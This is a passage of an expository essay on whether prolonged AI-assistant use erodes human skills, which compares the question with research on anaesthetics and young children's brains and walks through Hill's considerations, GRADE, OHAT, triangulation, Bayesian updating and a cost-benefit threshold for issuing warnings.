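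These pupils still had a teacher and ordinary maths lessons, and they had to decide which numbers to enter. The studies are good evidence that a tool can do part of a task without harming the skill when teaching continues, but they provide none about adults who have not divided by hand for 30 years.

### What is different about general-purpose AI

An AI assistant can take over much more of the work than these earlier tools. A calculator does the arithmetic after a pupil has decided what to calculate, and GPS chooses a route but the driver still drives. The engineer's assistant can find the fault, choose a repair and write it. The calculator studies are therefore only weak evidence that she will keep her skills. The pilots' trouble with navigation and failed instruments is more relevant, because those tasks, like debugging, involve working out what is wrong and what to do next.

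Pilots also have safeguards that most AI users lack. The pilots in Haslbeck and Kirchner's study had four simulator sessions a year, and *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration expects airlines to keep pilots practising manual flight. Few employers test engineers without AI, so engineers could lose more skill than pilots before anyone notices.

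But unlike an autopilot, AI can also teach, as some of the tutoring trials showed. Users also get practice from checking an assistant's work for mistakes, although this practice becomes rarer as assistants improve. How the engineer uses the assistant therefore probably affects their skills more than how a driver uses GPS affects theirs.

If the engineer is like the pilots, she will still be able to write code by hand after two years, perhaps a little slowly, but she will be worse at locating faults. A single score on the ten-fault test could hide this pattern, so the examiner should record separately whether she locates each fault and whether she can repair it after someone shows her where it is.

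## A precedent: anaesthetics and young children's brains

For more than twenty years, doctors have faced a similar problem in judging whether general anaesthetics given to babies and toddlers harm their thinking or behaviour years later. Any effect is probably too small to notice in a single child, and it may not appear until school age. Nobody can randomly assign children to have major surgery without an anaesthetic. The evidence also conflicts. Anaesthetics clearly harmed young animals, observational studies of children disagreed, and the largest randomised trial found no loss of intelligence. Before that trial had finished, American regulators had to decide whether to warn parents.

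The comparison with AI is limited because anaesthetics act chemically on a developing brain, whereas an AI assistant changes what a person practises. The engineer might recover a lost skill by debugging by hand for a month, but practice cannot bring back nerve cells that died in infancy. We can still use the research on anaesthetics to see how well the early evidence held up once researchers ran better studies, but not to judge whether AI weakens skills.

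### Nerve-cell death in rodents and monkeys

The first animal study appeared in 1999, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2016). General anaesthetics reduce brain activity by blocking NMDA receptors, which help nerve cells excite one another, or by strengthening the effect of GABA, a chemical that makes them less active. Experimenters gave these drugs to young rodents whose brains were rapidly forming connections. Large numbers of nerve cells died by apoptosis, in which a cell destroys itself, and some animals later had lasting trouble with learning and memory. In a 2010 experiment, young rodents had memory damage but adults did not, which suggests that age at exposure matters.

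Evidence that anaesthetics harm rat pups doesn't establish that they harm toddlers. *Sedative medications*, a review of drugs for critically ill children, warns that rodent experiments often use far higher concentrations than doctors give to patients, and that rodent brains develop on a different timetable. It is also hard to keep a tiny anaesthetised animal's breathing and blood pressure normal, so some cells may have died from lack of oxygen rather than from the drug.

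Researchers could largely rule out that last explanation in newborn macaque monkeys by caring for them with equipment and methods much like those used for human babies. The monkeys' nerve cells also died, but only after long exposures. The FDA summarises the results as follows.

| Monkeys | Drug and duration | More nerve-cell death? |
|---|---|---|
| Fetuses, through the mother | Ketamine, 24 hours | Yes |
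| Fetuses, through the mother | Isoflurane or propofol, 5 hours | Yes |
| Newborns | Ketamine, 3 hours | No |
| Newborns | Ketamine, 24 hours | Yes |
| Newborns | Isoflurane with nitrous oxide, or propofol, 5 hours or more | Yes |

In a US registry of 1.5 million procedures on children, the median anaesthetic lasted 57 minutes. Even the shortest harmful exposure in the table is more than five times as long. The table doesn't show that three hours is a safe limit, because the three-hour result is for ketamine alone and three hours of isoflurane might still do harm. Nobody knows how to convert hours of anaesthesia in a monkey into hours in a child.

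### Children who needed an operation

Between 2009 and 2014, researchers published several observational studies comparing children who had received anaesthetics with children who had not. Some found more learning disabilities, developmental delays or attention problems among the exposed children, particularly after long or repeated exposures. Others found no difference.

The main difficulty was *confounding by indication*, which arises when the reason for a treatment also affects the outcome. Children have anaesthetics because something is wrong with them. They may have been born early, have a heart defect or have spent weeks in hospital, and each of these can itself affect development. The bias can also hide any harm from the anaesthetic. For example, removing the tonsils of a child who can't breathe properly at night can improve her behaviour.

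Confounding by indication can even make harm appear to rise with the dose. Suppose anaesthetics have no effect, and 20 per cent of children born very early have learning problems, compared with 5 per cent of other children. Suppose also that children born very early make up 5 per cent of those who never have an operation, 15 per cent of those who have one and 40 per cent of those who have several. About 6, 7 and 11 per cent of these groups, respectively, will then have learning problems. The rate rises only because children born very early need more operations, but a steady increase like this would usually strengthen the case for a causal effect.

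The Japanese study *Association between general anesthesia in early childhood and neurodevelopment* gives an idea of how large such differences can be. It followed children born at full term through questionnaires their mothers completed every six months. Children who had an anaesthetic before their first birthday had 3.5 times the odds of delayed movement skills at 18 months (95 per cent interval 2.75 to 4.49). If we treat this as a risk ratio, which is reasonable for an uncommon outcome, the E-value is about 6.5. A serious heart defect, for example, could easily be that strongly linked both to having surgery and to walking late, so even an E-value this high doesn't rule out confounding.

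After age three, the only difference was in problem solving at age four. The children may have recovered from their illnesses, or from a temporary effect of the drugs. Either way, a study that stopped at 18 months would have produced much more alarming results.

Other researchers compared children within families. A study of twins concluded that anaesthesia does not cause learning problems, but it could have missed a modest effect. According to *The effects of anaesthesia on the developing brain*, only 130 pairs included one twin who had had surgery and one who had not, and only 110 of these pairs had school achievement scores. *Influence of surgical procedures and general anesthesia on child development* compared siblings across a whole Canadian province. Children who had surgery before starting school did not have more developmental problems than their siblings who had not. For communication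 skills and general knowledge, the odds ratio was 0.90 (0.77 to 1.05).

In most of these families, only one sibling had the condition that needed surgery. That difference would tend to make anaesthesia look harmful, so the failure to find harm is more convincing than a finding of harm would have been.

### The December 2016 warning

The FDA had been discussing the problem for years. According to *A Double-Edged Sword*, members of its advisory committee agreed in 2007 that doctors should put off elective procedures in children under three, but thought the evidence was too weak to justify changing how doctors gave anaesthetics.

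On 14 December 2016, the FDA went further and warned that "repeated or lengthy use" of general anaesthetics and sedatives in children under three, or in women in the last third of pregnancy, "may affect the development of children's brains". Manufacturers had to add warnings to the labels of 11 drugs. The FDA advised doctors to weigh the risks especially carefully when a procedure might last more than three hours or a young child needed several procedures.

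The age limit came from comparing brain growth across species. FDA thought the vulnerable period probably ran from the last third of pregnancy through the first year of life, but might extend to about age three. The clearest evidence for the warning came from animals. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* says regulators otherwise had mainly studies of old records and few data from studies that followed children over time. FDA said it was unclear whether the problems in those children came from the drugs, the surgery or the underlying illness.

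But in the same warning, FDA said that one fairly short anaesthetic was "unlikely to have negative effects on behavior or learning". It based this on the animal experiments, which had not predicted harm from exposures under three hours, and on two human studies, a comparison of siblings and a randomised trial that had so far tested 532 children at age two.

The FDA also told parents not to delay surgery for life-threatening conditions or others such as a cleft lip, and pointed out that untreated pain can itself harm a child's developing nervous system. It could not recommend any of the 11 drugs over the others, because nobody had shown that one was safer.

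### Three studies that measured IQ

The randomised trial, known as GAS, avoided the problem of withholding an anaesthetic by studying groin hernia repair in babies. Surgeons can do this operation under general anaesthesia, or while the baby is awake with the lower body numbed by an injection near the spine. The trial assigned 722 infants at 28 hospitals in seven countries to one method or the other. Those who had a general anaesthetic received the drug sevoflurane for a median of 54 minutes, and none for as long as two hours. Psychologists tested the children's IQ at age five, in nearly all cases without knowing which anaesthetic the child had received.

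The sibling study, PANDA, tested 105 pairs at ages 8 to 15. One child in each pair had a single hernia repair under general anaesthesia before age three, and the other had received no anaesthetic by that age. The third study, MASK, included 997 children born in one Minnesota county. HealthDay's *Anesthesia before age 3 not linked to intelligence deficits* (2018) reports that 411 had received no anaesthetic before age three, 380 had received one and 206 had received several. The researchers selected children partly by their estimated likelihood of needing an anaesthetic, to make the groups more alike. *Neuropsychological and behavioral outcomes after exposure of young children* reports the IQ results for MASK.

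In the table, a minus sign means that children who had a general anaesthetic scored lower.

| Study | Exposure | Age at test | IQ difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAS, randomised | One, median 54 minutes | 5 | −0.2 (−3.1 to 2.6) |
| PANDA, siblings | One, median 80 minutes | 8–15 | 0.2 (−2.6 to 2.9) |
| MASK, matched groups | One | 8–12 or 15–20 | −0.5 (−2.8 to 1.9) |
| MASK, matched groups | Several | 8–12 or 15–20 | −1.3 (−3.8 to 1.2) |

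GAS was an equivalence test, and its researchers decided in advance that a difference of less than five IQ points would be too small to matter. The whole confidence interval lies within that margin, which is strong evidence that an hour of anaesthesia in infancy does not lower IQ by five points or more.

But five points is five times the loss EFSA used as its threshold for lead. GAS can't rule out a loss of one point, or even three. Ruling out a one-point loss would take about 2,800 children per group, even if the true effect were zero. So whether GAS settled the question for short exposures depends on the smallest effect that matters, which is partly a value judgement.

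GAS also had practical problems that a long AI trial would share. In the group that was supposed to stay awake, 69 babies received some general anaesthetic, usually because the injection had not worked well enough. The researchers left these babies out of the main analysis. Counting them in the awake group, as trials normally do, would have made the two groups look more alike, and equivalence would have been easier to show. The researchers also ran the analysis with them included, and the result hardly changed.

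About a quarter of the families had dropped out by the time the children were five, and children who had scored poorly at age two were more likely to be missing. The two groups lost similar numbers, so this probably did little to bias the comparison, but it makes the result a weaker guide to the most vulnerable children. More than four-fifths of the babies were boys, because this kind of hernia is much more common in boys.

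### Behaviour instead of intelligence

Other outcomes in these studies were less reassuring. In MASK, children who had received several anaesthetics processed information more slowly and had poorer fine motor skills. Their parents also reported more problems with reading, behaviour and executive function, which includes planning and controlling impulses. Children who had received only one anaesthetic did not have these deficits in processing speed and fine motor skills.

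In GAS, parents rated children who had been under general anaesthesia 2.7 points worse on executive function (0.1 to 5.2), or about 0.2 standard deviations. This difference can't come from the operation, because both groups had the same one. But the trial compared about 25 scores besides IQ, and chance alone would probably produce one difference like this.

The behavioural results in PANDA depended on how the researchers analysed them. Parents rated the exposed children 3.2 points higher than their siblings for anxiety and withdrawal. However, 90 per cent of the exposed children were boys, compared with 56 per cent of their siblings, and the difference in scores did not appear in the 42 same-sex pairs. Scores in the abnormal range were also more common among exposed children, at 21 per cent compared with 10 per cent of their siblings. That difference remained after the researchers adjusted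 for sex, though the FDA thought it might be due to chance.

*Perioperative management of infant inguinal hernia surgery* cites a pooled analysis that included GAS. Children who had one brief anaesthetic scored no lower on intelligence tests, but their parents reported more behaviour problems. The differences were small and in the same direction in all the studies.

Relying on parents' reports is a serious weakness. About half the parents in GAS knew which anaesthetic their child had received, and nearly all parents in the other two studies must have known whether their child had been under anaesthesia. A parent who has worried about the drugs may notice more problems. The slower processing and poorer motor skills in MASK are harder to explain this way, because they were measured with tests. But children who need several operations are also more likely to have been born early or to have other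 illnesses.

The pattern resembles results from monkeys. In one study, infant monkeys exposed to anaesthetics later behaved differently but did as well as unexposed monkeys on working memory and mental flexibility. Other experiments found more anxiety and fear. These results only weakly support a real effect in children. The early rodent experiments had pointed to problems with learning and memory, and much of the evidence on monkeys' behaviour appeared only after 2016. With so many species, drugs and tests to choose from, some animal result would resemble almost any finding in children.

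Researchers have also given monkeys and children the same tests. Macaques that received ketamine as infants did worse on parts of a set of computerised tasks. *Performance on the Operant Test Battery in young children* reports that children in MASK took five of these tasks, and none of their 15 scores depended on exposure to anaesthesia after correction for multiple comparisons. The monkeys had been anaesthetised for far longer, so the results don't contradict each other. But predicting the children's scores from the monkeys' would have overestimated the harm. Animals seem to have been a better guide to the kind of effect than to its size.

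Using IQ as the main outcome may also have hidden an effect. The GAS researchers reasonably chose it because the damage in animals' brains was widespread, which suggested a general decline, and because IQ at five predicts adult IQ well. But an overall score can hide a narrow loss, as a single score on the engineer's ten-fault test could. If a test averaged four abilities equally and a drug lowered one of them by four points, the average would fall by only one point, which GAS was too small to detect.

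Specialists still disagree about whether anaesthetics harm children. Those who suspect they do argue that damage found in so many species probably occurs in humans too. Sceptics point to the equal IQs, the long exposures in animals and the many other things that happen around an operation, such as inflammation, low blood pressure and stress. *Anesthesia and the developing brain* (2018), an account of an expert meeting in Genoa, describes "considerable debate" over whether the animal findings matter in practice. The experts wanted more laboratory work and larger observational studies, but accepted that even large ones have limits. *Sedative medications* concludes that there is still no clear answer.

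Both sides can accept that one short anaesthetic is very unlikely to cause a large loss of intelligence. It could still have a small effect on behaviour, and the evidence on long or repeated exposures is much weaker.

### Trials of longer exposures and lower doses

The FDA had warned about repeated anaesthetics and procedures longer than three hours. GAS could not test either, because every child in the trial had a single operation of less than two hours. Its result mainly confirmed what the FDA had already said about short exposures.

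A trial in children with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs, gives some evidence on repeated exposure. Doctors had randomly assigned infants to regular lung examinations under general anaesthesia or to standard care, to find out which was better for their lungs. Researchers later tested the children's attention, processing speed and executive function, and those who had received more anaesthetics did not do significantly worse. Random assignment makes confounding by indication much less of a concern here than in MASK. But the original trial included fewer than 200 infants, and the comparison group had received some anaesthetics too, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

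Most long operations are impossible without a general anaesthetic, so other researchers have compared a standard dose with a lower one. Ji and colleagues (2025) enrolled 400 children under two having a single operation. Half received sevoflurane alone, and the rest received less sevoflurane plus dexmedetomidine and remifentanil, two drugs that animal studies suggest may be less harmful to the brain. The second group's average sevoflurane concentration was about a third lower.

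At about two and a half, the children who had received less sevoflurane had an average IQ of 102.5, and the others 103.6. The difference of −1.1 points (−3.9 to 1.7) is no sign that the lower dose protected them. But the operations lasted only about 75 minutes, so this trial doesn't test long exposures either. Results for its main outcome, IQ at age five, are not yet available.

The T-REX trial compares similar treatments in longer operations. It enrolled 450 children under two whose anaesthetic was expected to last at least two hours, according to *T-REX trial*, a page from the Australian and New Zealand College of Anaesthetists. The main outcome is IQ at age three, and those results do not appear to have been published yet. In May 2026, almost ten years after the FDA warning, a copy of the trial's registry entry, *Neurodevelopmental Outcome After Standard Dose Sevoflurane Versus Low-dose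 Sevoflurane/Dexmedetomidine/Remifentanil Anaesthesia*, still listed the trial as active.

Even when the results arrive, they may be hard to interpret. If both groups have the same IQ, the two doses could be equally safe or equally harmful. If the low-dose group does better, the lower dose of sevoflurane may not be the reason, because low blood pressure during surgery was about 12 percentage points less common in that group.

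Employers could use a similar design when nobody will agree to work without AI. They could randomly give some engineers an assistant that writes complete repairs and others one that offers only hints, then test everyone without AI after two years. If the first group scored lower, that would be good evidence that complete repairs harm unassisted performance more than hints do. If the scores were equal, both assistants might have weakened the engineers' debugging, or neither might have. Even a small group working without AI would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

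## Combining the evidence into a degree of confidence

Specialists still disagree about whether anaesthetics harm children, even though they have animal experiments, sibling comparisons and a large randomised trial. The evidence on AI and skills is just as mixed, and it includes no trial of that quality. Researchers have several methods for combining such evidence. Each makes it easier to see which studies and assumptions a conclusion depends on, but none gives an automatic answer.

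### Hill's nine considerations

In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), the British medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill suggested nine things for doctors to consider when deciding whether something in people's surroundings causes an illness. The table applies them to the claim that prolonged AI use weakens skills.

| Consideration | Hill's question | Evidence on AI and skills |
|---|---|---|
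| Strength | How large is the association? | Mostly modest, such as a fall of about a fifth in the Polish adenoma detection rate |
| Consistency | Have different researchers found it in different circumstances? | Fairly often for learners who hand over the work, but not for experienced doctors |
| Specificity | Is the harm confined to particular people or outcomes? | In maths software, students' results fell on word problems relative to graph problems |
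| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Yes in trials, unclear in surveys |
| Gradient | Does more exposure bring more harm? | Heavier users report less critical thinking, but confounding could explain this |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Yes, people forget what they don't practise |
| Coherence | Does the claim fit other established facts? | It fits research on forgetting |
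| Experiment | Does removing the exposure reduce the harm? | Hardly anyone has tested this |
| Analogy | Do similar exposures cause similar harm? | Pilots struggled with navigation they had not practised, but calculators did little harm |

Hill meant this list to help people decide whether another explanation was at least as likely as cause and effect. He did not mean it as a checklist, a point that EFSA's *Draft for internal testing Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence* repeats. He thought that no item could prove causation and that none was indispensable.

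One study can sometimes be enough to establish a harm if the effect is very large. Hill described a nickel refinery in South Wales where 16 of about a thousand workers and pensioners died of lung cancer in ten years, when about one such death would have been normal. He accepted this as proof of a serious hazard, although he knew of no similar study and nobody had identified the substance responsible. No study of AI and skills has found an effect that large.

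The list's main weakness is that it has no weights, so someone who cares most about plausibility will be convinced that AI weakens skills, while someone who cares most about strength and consistency will not. Some items also deserve less weight than Hill gave them. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, point out that confounding can easily produce a gradient, and they see little use for coherence or analogy. They suggest replacing specificity with a check on an outcome that the exposure should not affect.

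### GRADE

Medical reviewers most often use a system called GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation. They take one outcome at a time and rate their certainty about the size of the effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Shimonovich and colleagues explain that randomised trials start at high and other studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five problems:

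- bias in the studies
- differences between results that nobody can explain
- indirectness, when the people, exposure or outcome differ from those in question
- imprecision, usually a wide confidence interval
- signs that researchers left disappointing results unpublished.

Reviewers lower the rating by one level for a serious problem and by two for a very serious one. They can raise the rating of a non-randomised study if the effect is large, if it grows with exposure, or if the remaining confounding would have hidden the effect.

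For the question about the engineer's two years with an assistant, the fraction trials start at high confidence. Ten minutes of fractions is so different from two years of debugging that a reviewer might take off two levels for indirectness, which leaves them at low. The Polish colonoscopy study starts at low and drops to very low because other things also changed when the doctors got AI.

GRADE's great strength is that readers who disagree with a rating can point to the exact step they think is wrong. But the starting level of confidence depends heavily on whether researchers used random assignment. Shimonovich and colleagues note that GRADE does not distinguish natural experiments, in which outside events decide who is exposed, from other non-randomised studies. Evidence from a firm that gave out AI licences alphabetically would therefore start at the same level as evidence from an online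 survey.

### Rating human and animal evidence separately

GRADE's developers designed it mainly for medical treatments, which researchers can usually test on people. Toxicologists often have good experiments on rats and poor studies of humans. The US National Toxicology Program's Office of Health Assessment and Translation (OHAT) therefore runs its own version of GRADE.

In *Systematic Review and Evidence Integration for Literature-Based Environmental Health Science Assessments*, Rooney, Boyles and colleagues (2014) divide a review into seven steps. Reviewers first set the question and the rules, then find the studies, extract the data and judge each study's risk of bias. In the fifth and sixth steps, they rate the human and animal evidence separately, raising and lowering confidence much as in GRADE. In the seventh, they combine the two ratings with evidence about mechanisms and assign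 one of five labels: a known, presumed or suspected hazard to humans, not classifiable, or not identified as a hazard.

With anaesthetics, rating the animal and human studies separately would keep the clear harm to young animals from making the conflicting studies of children look stronger than they were. For AI, the animal rating would be "inadequate evidence", because no animal experiment tests anything like an AI assistant. The same separation is still useful for research on autopilots and satellite navigation. A reviewer can first rate the studies of AI users alone, then ask whether that research should change the conclusion.

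OHAT's *Handbook for Conducting a Literature-Based Health Assessment* (2019) is also better suited than GRADE to small, slow effects. GRADE counts an effect as large when the risk at least doubles or halves. OHAT is reluctant to apply this rule because a small average effect, such as the loss of IQ from lead, can do great harm across a population. It also reserves the phrase "evidence of no health effect" for cases where reviewers have high confidence in the studies. If the studies are poor, it calls the evidence "inadequate", which an employer would interpret very differently.

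Both systems also take into account which way a bias would push the result. The handbook gives the example of two studies that found no link between vaccines and autism. After the publicity about a supposed link, parents of autistic children were more likely to remember vaccinations, which should have created a false association. The studies still found none, so they deserve more confidence. Similarly, in the Chinese school records, stronger pupils were slightly more likely to take up AI, which should have made it look helpful, so the lower exam results among AI users are a little more convincing.

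OHAT's labels are less helpful, because reviewers assign them before considering how much exposure people have. An engineer who never debugged again would surely get worse at it, so AI is almost certainly a "hazard" to skill at some level of use, but employers need to know what happens at ordinary levels of use. The order in which reviewers combine evidence can also matter. According to *A framework for integrating evidence to assess hazards and risk*, two ways of organising the same data sometimes lead to different conclusions.

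### Triangulation

In *triangulation*, researchers look for agreement among methods that are likely to go wrong in different ways. They list the main bias in each study, work out which way it would push the result, and ask whether any single error could explain all the findings.

Hill gave an example of why repeating one method is not enough. Suppose researchers ask patients having an urgent operation for a stomach ulcer about recent crises at home, and compare their answers with those of patients having a hernia repaired. A man whose wife has just left him can't postpone the ulcer operation, but he may well postpone the hernia repair. Ulcer patients will therefore report more crises every time researchers repeat the study, even if stress has nothing to do with ulcers. Hill gave much more weight to similar results "reached in quite different ways".

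Three sources of evidence with different weaknesses support the claim that learners who hand over their practice to AI learn less. The trial of developers learning a new library was small, pupils in the Chinese school records may have misremembered when they started using AI, and a general decline in reading could have affected the maths-software data. But misremembered dates can't explain the developers' quiz scores, and a general decline in reading wouldn't make Chinese pupils' marks fall just after they started using AI.

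The colonoscopy studies in Poland and Japan are probably biased in opposite directions, so their results could differ even if AI had the same modest effect, or none, in both countries.

Triangulation has no agreed way of turning partial agreement between studies into a confidence rating, and it is easy to abuse. A researcher who already believes in deskilling can pick three studies that agree and call the result triangulation. Agreement also means little if the studies are biased in the same direction. A survey and an interview study may both find that people think AI has weakened their skills only because both recruited people who were worried about it.

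### Why trials do not always come first

Many textbooks rank randomised trials above observational studies, and observational studies above animal experiments. This ranking works reasonably well when all the studies address the same question, but these studies address different ones. The fraction trials provide fairly reliable evidence about how ten minutes of AI help affects performance on the next few problems, while the Polish study provides much less reliable evidence about how three months of it affects experienced doctors. Even if the trials had found no loss, they would not have shown that the doctors' skills were safe.

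An estimate can be wrong about the people in the study, or right about them and wrong about the engineer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the typical error of the first kind is 0.15 standard deviations for a short trial and 0.30 for a confounded study lasting months. Suppose the typical error from applying the result to the engineer's two years is 0.50 for the short trial and 0.20 for the longer study. If the two errors are independent, the typical total error is

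√(0.15² + 0.50²) ≈ 0.52 for the trial, and √(0.30² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.36 for the observational study.

The confounded study is the better guide with these numbers, but the trial could easily be better if it were longer or the confounding were worse. OHAT also expects longer studies to be more informative, and it lets reviewers treat a short exposure as indirectness. A ranking is therefore useful only among studies of the same question.

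A randomised trial in real work, lasting months, would give stronger evidence than either kind of study. *When AI performs, what remains?* describes one by Autor and colleagues, in which 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms took part in a three-month test of an AI drafting assistant. While the AI was available, it improved juniors' drafting the most. The lawyers then did a different task without AI, marking up a document. On that task, the benefit of having used AI was concentrated among senior lawyers, and juniors showed no average gain.

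This is the best evidence so far against a general loss of skill among experienced professionals. It is less reassuring about the skill they handed over to AI, because marking up a document is a different skill from drafting one, and three months is still a short time.

The same review reports that customer-support agents kept part of their productivity gain when their AI assistant was down. That assistant had learned from the firm's best agents, so the others could pick up better answers from it. The engineer may learn much less from an assistant that writes her repairs for her.

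### A worked example with probabilities

Bayes' rule provides a way to calculate how much each piece of evidence should change someone's mind. The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For each result, the *likelihood ratio* is the chance of seeing it if the claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Then

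new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A manager might start with a 20 per cent probability, or odds of 0.25, that two years with an assistant lowers experienced engineers' scores on the ten-fault test by an average of at least 0.4 faults. That is the threshold that would justify the firm's practice sessions. She thinks a fall like the one in Poland had a 40 per cent chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 2, so her odds rise to 0.5 and her probability to 33 per cent.

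All the numbers in the next table are illustrative. Another manager could reasonably choose different ones.

| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio, each study counted separately | Ratio, studies counted as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short trials that found an immediate loss | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Three surveys of AI use and critical thinking | 90% each | 60% each | 3.4 | 1.5 |
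| Polish colonoscopies; cancer specialists; pilots | 40%; 90%; 60% | 20%; 60%; 40% | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Colonoscopies in Japan and Norway | 60% each | 75% each | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| Patent lawyers | 30% | 50% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **All evidence together** | | | **7.0** | **1.7** |
| **Probability, starting from 20%** | | | **64%** | **30%** |

If the manager treats every study as independent, she concludes that the claim is probably true, but her confidence falls by more than half, to 30 per cent, if she counts studies that share a weakness as a single study.

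For example, each of the three surveys has a 90 per cent chance of finding the correlation if the claim is true and a 60 per cent chance if it is false. If their errors were unrelated, all three would find it 73 per cent of the time if the claim is true and only 22 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) if it is false, a ratio of 3.4. But all three relied on people rating their own thinking and their own AI use. If this can create the correlation in one survey, it will probably do so in the others, so the chance that all three find it when the claim is false stays close to 60 per cent. The second and third surveys then add almost nothing, and the ratio is only about 1.5.

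Counting the other studies as one is harsher. The studies of Polish doctors, cancer specialists and pilots all lacked a proper comparison group, so the manager uses only the largest of their three ratios. But a change in Polish patients can't explain why pilots misread their position. If she multiplies those three ratios as before and still merges the surveys and the two reassuring colonoscopy studies, she reaches 49 per cent. Given her other numbers, a sensible answer probably lies between 30 and 49 per cent.

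The starting probability matters as much as the evidence. With the studies merged, someone who began at 10 per cent would finish at 16 per cent, and someone who began at 50 per cent would finish at 63 per cent. They could agree about every study and still disagree about the claim.

One sound study would do more to bring the managers' estimates together. Suppose a two-year comparison had an 80 per cent chance of finding a loss if the claim is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. Finding a loss would raise the first manager's probability from 30 to 78 per cent, and finding none would lower it to 9 per cent.

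### Confidence in three claims

The engineer's case is one version of the worry about AI, and the next table rates three broader claims using GRADE's four levels. These levels describe how far the evidence can be trusted, not the probability that a claim is true. "Very low" means that the evidence gives almost no reason to accept or reject the claim.

| Claim | Direct evidence | Indirect evidence | Main weakness | Confidence |
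|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners form less skill in a session when AI does the work they need to practise | Randomised trials with coding and fractions | School records and maths-software data covering months | Most trials tested people immediately, and few randomised how they used AI | Moderate |
| Experienced professionals lose established skill over months of AI use | A fall in Polish colonoscopies, no clear fall in Japan or Norway, and better unassisted work by senior patent lawyers | Pilots' trouble with navigation, and studies of forgetting | Few professions, and no comparison group without AI in the colonoscopy studies | Low |
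| AI use lowers general reasoning over years | None | Surveys of self-rated thinking, and small studies of satellite navigation | Nobody has followed people's reasoning for long enough | Very low |

The first claim gets the highest rating because randomised trials tested it directly and similar results came from studies with different weaknesses. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) cites a further trial by Wiles and colleagues, in which almost 1,000 management consultants were given data-science tasks. Those with AI did better on the tasks but worse on technical questions about the skills involved. The rating applies only when AI replaces practice, because students learned more in several trials in which AI explained things or asked them questions.

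For professionals, the evidence is consistent with either a small loss of skill or none. The effect could plausibly differ between a doctor who still examines every patient and an engineer who has stopped debugging, so a hospital can't safely apply the lawyers' result to its endoscopists or the Polish result to its accountants.

Newspapers make the third claim most often, and it has the least support. Some indirect evidence points the other way. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an analysis of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used digital technology were less likely to have cognitive impairment. This is weak reassurance, since people whose memory is failing may stop using computers, and most of the technology was not AI.

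A mathematical model can't substitute for long trials either. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* uses equations to represent how AI might affect reasoning and accumulated knowledge over a lifetime. The model can produce either improvement or decline, depending on the parameter values its developers choose. Only measurements of real people could show which values are right.

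### What recent reviews conclude

*Augmentation or erosion?* (José Daniel Sánchez, October 2026) is the most cautious recent review of clinical evidence. It found direct evidence of lost unassisted skill in only one study, the Polish one. Sánchez calls a claim "demonstrated" if at least one suitable randomised or prospective study supports it, and a "signal" if it depends on a single study or a design open to confounding. The fall in Poland is a signal, which agrees with the low rating in the table.

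The count of one needs some care because Sánchez chose the studies alone, did not try to find every relevant one and considered only doctors' diagnostic work. In the review's section on skill retention, Sánchez does not discuss the 2025 study from Japan, which found no decline. Sánchez also warns against treating weak evidence of harm as evidence of safety, because researchers usually design trials to detect benefits and seldom make them large enough to detect harms. The warning is fair and applies equally to the trials of AI tutors.

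*When AI performs, what remains?* covers far more occupations and comes to a similar view. Its researchers looked for evidence against skill loss, such as the gains that customer-support agents kept during outages. It finds that most studies measure individuals over minutes to weeks, and that claims about whole organisations are largely inferred from those individuals. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* calls it an open question whether generative AI will differ from calculators, which did not erode students' skills.

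Other publications reach much stronger conclusions from many of the same studies. Chalkidis and Søgaard conclude that relying too much on generative AI increases the risk of cognitive decline. Their evidence includes two of the three surveys, as well as the MIT essay study and the Polish colonoscopy study. They describe the Polish study's main result as if it came from random assignment, but it came from comparing two periods. With that mistake corrected, their evidence supports concern about learners but not a general decline in thinking.

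Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, write that empirical evidence increasingly supports the idea that critical thinking and professional judgement weaken without practice. Their example is the year-long study of cancer specialists, in which the only test without AI was an informal exercise with a couple of staff. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) finds that evidence "converges" on harm to critical thinking when people use AI often and without guidance. But a review that sets out to collect negative effects can't show how common they are compared with positive ones. More usefully, it reports an analysis by Qu and colleagues in which AI produced large learning gains overall but smaller gains or even losses in higher-order skills.

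Readers who see the same claim in several articles may also mistake repetition for independent evidence. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls the Polish study the clearest real-world demonstration that continuous AI support can weaken unaided performance, and uses it to warn about psychologists' diagnostic skills, but contains no new measurement of anyone's skill. In the manager's calculation, that article, *Brainrot* and every other paper that relies on the Polish study would share a single likelihood ratio of 2.

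## When to warn before the evidence is decisive

The manager in the previous section estimated a probability of between 30 and 49 per cent that two years with an assistant lowers experienced engineers' scores on the ten-fault test by at least 0.4 faults. She still has to decide what to tell them. Another manager could accept her estimate but oppose a warning because he thinks a false alarm would do a lot of damage. People who argue about warnings often confuse how probable the harm is with how probable it must be to justify a particular response.

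### A threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the harm is real. If a warning brings a net benefit B when the harm is real and a net cost C when it is not, its expected value is

pB − (1 − p)C.

This is above zero when p is greater than

C / (B + C).

Suppose an email advises engineers to trace one fault a week by hand. Following the advice takes 1 unit of working time and, if AI does weaken debugging, prevents 10 units of loss. So C = 1, B = 10 − 1 = 9, and the threshold is 1 / (9 + 1), or 10 per cent. The manager thinks the claim is more likely false than true, but she should still send the email if she puts its probability above 10 per cent.

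A ban on using the assistant for debugging might prevent 30 units of loss but cause 24 by slowing work. That makes C = 24 and B = 6, so she would need to be 80 per cent sure. If the ban caused more than 30 units of loss, she could not justify it even if she were certain.

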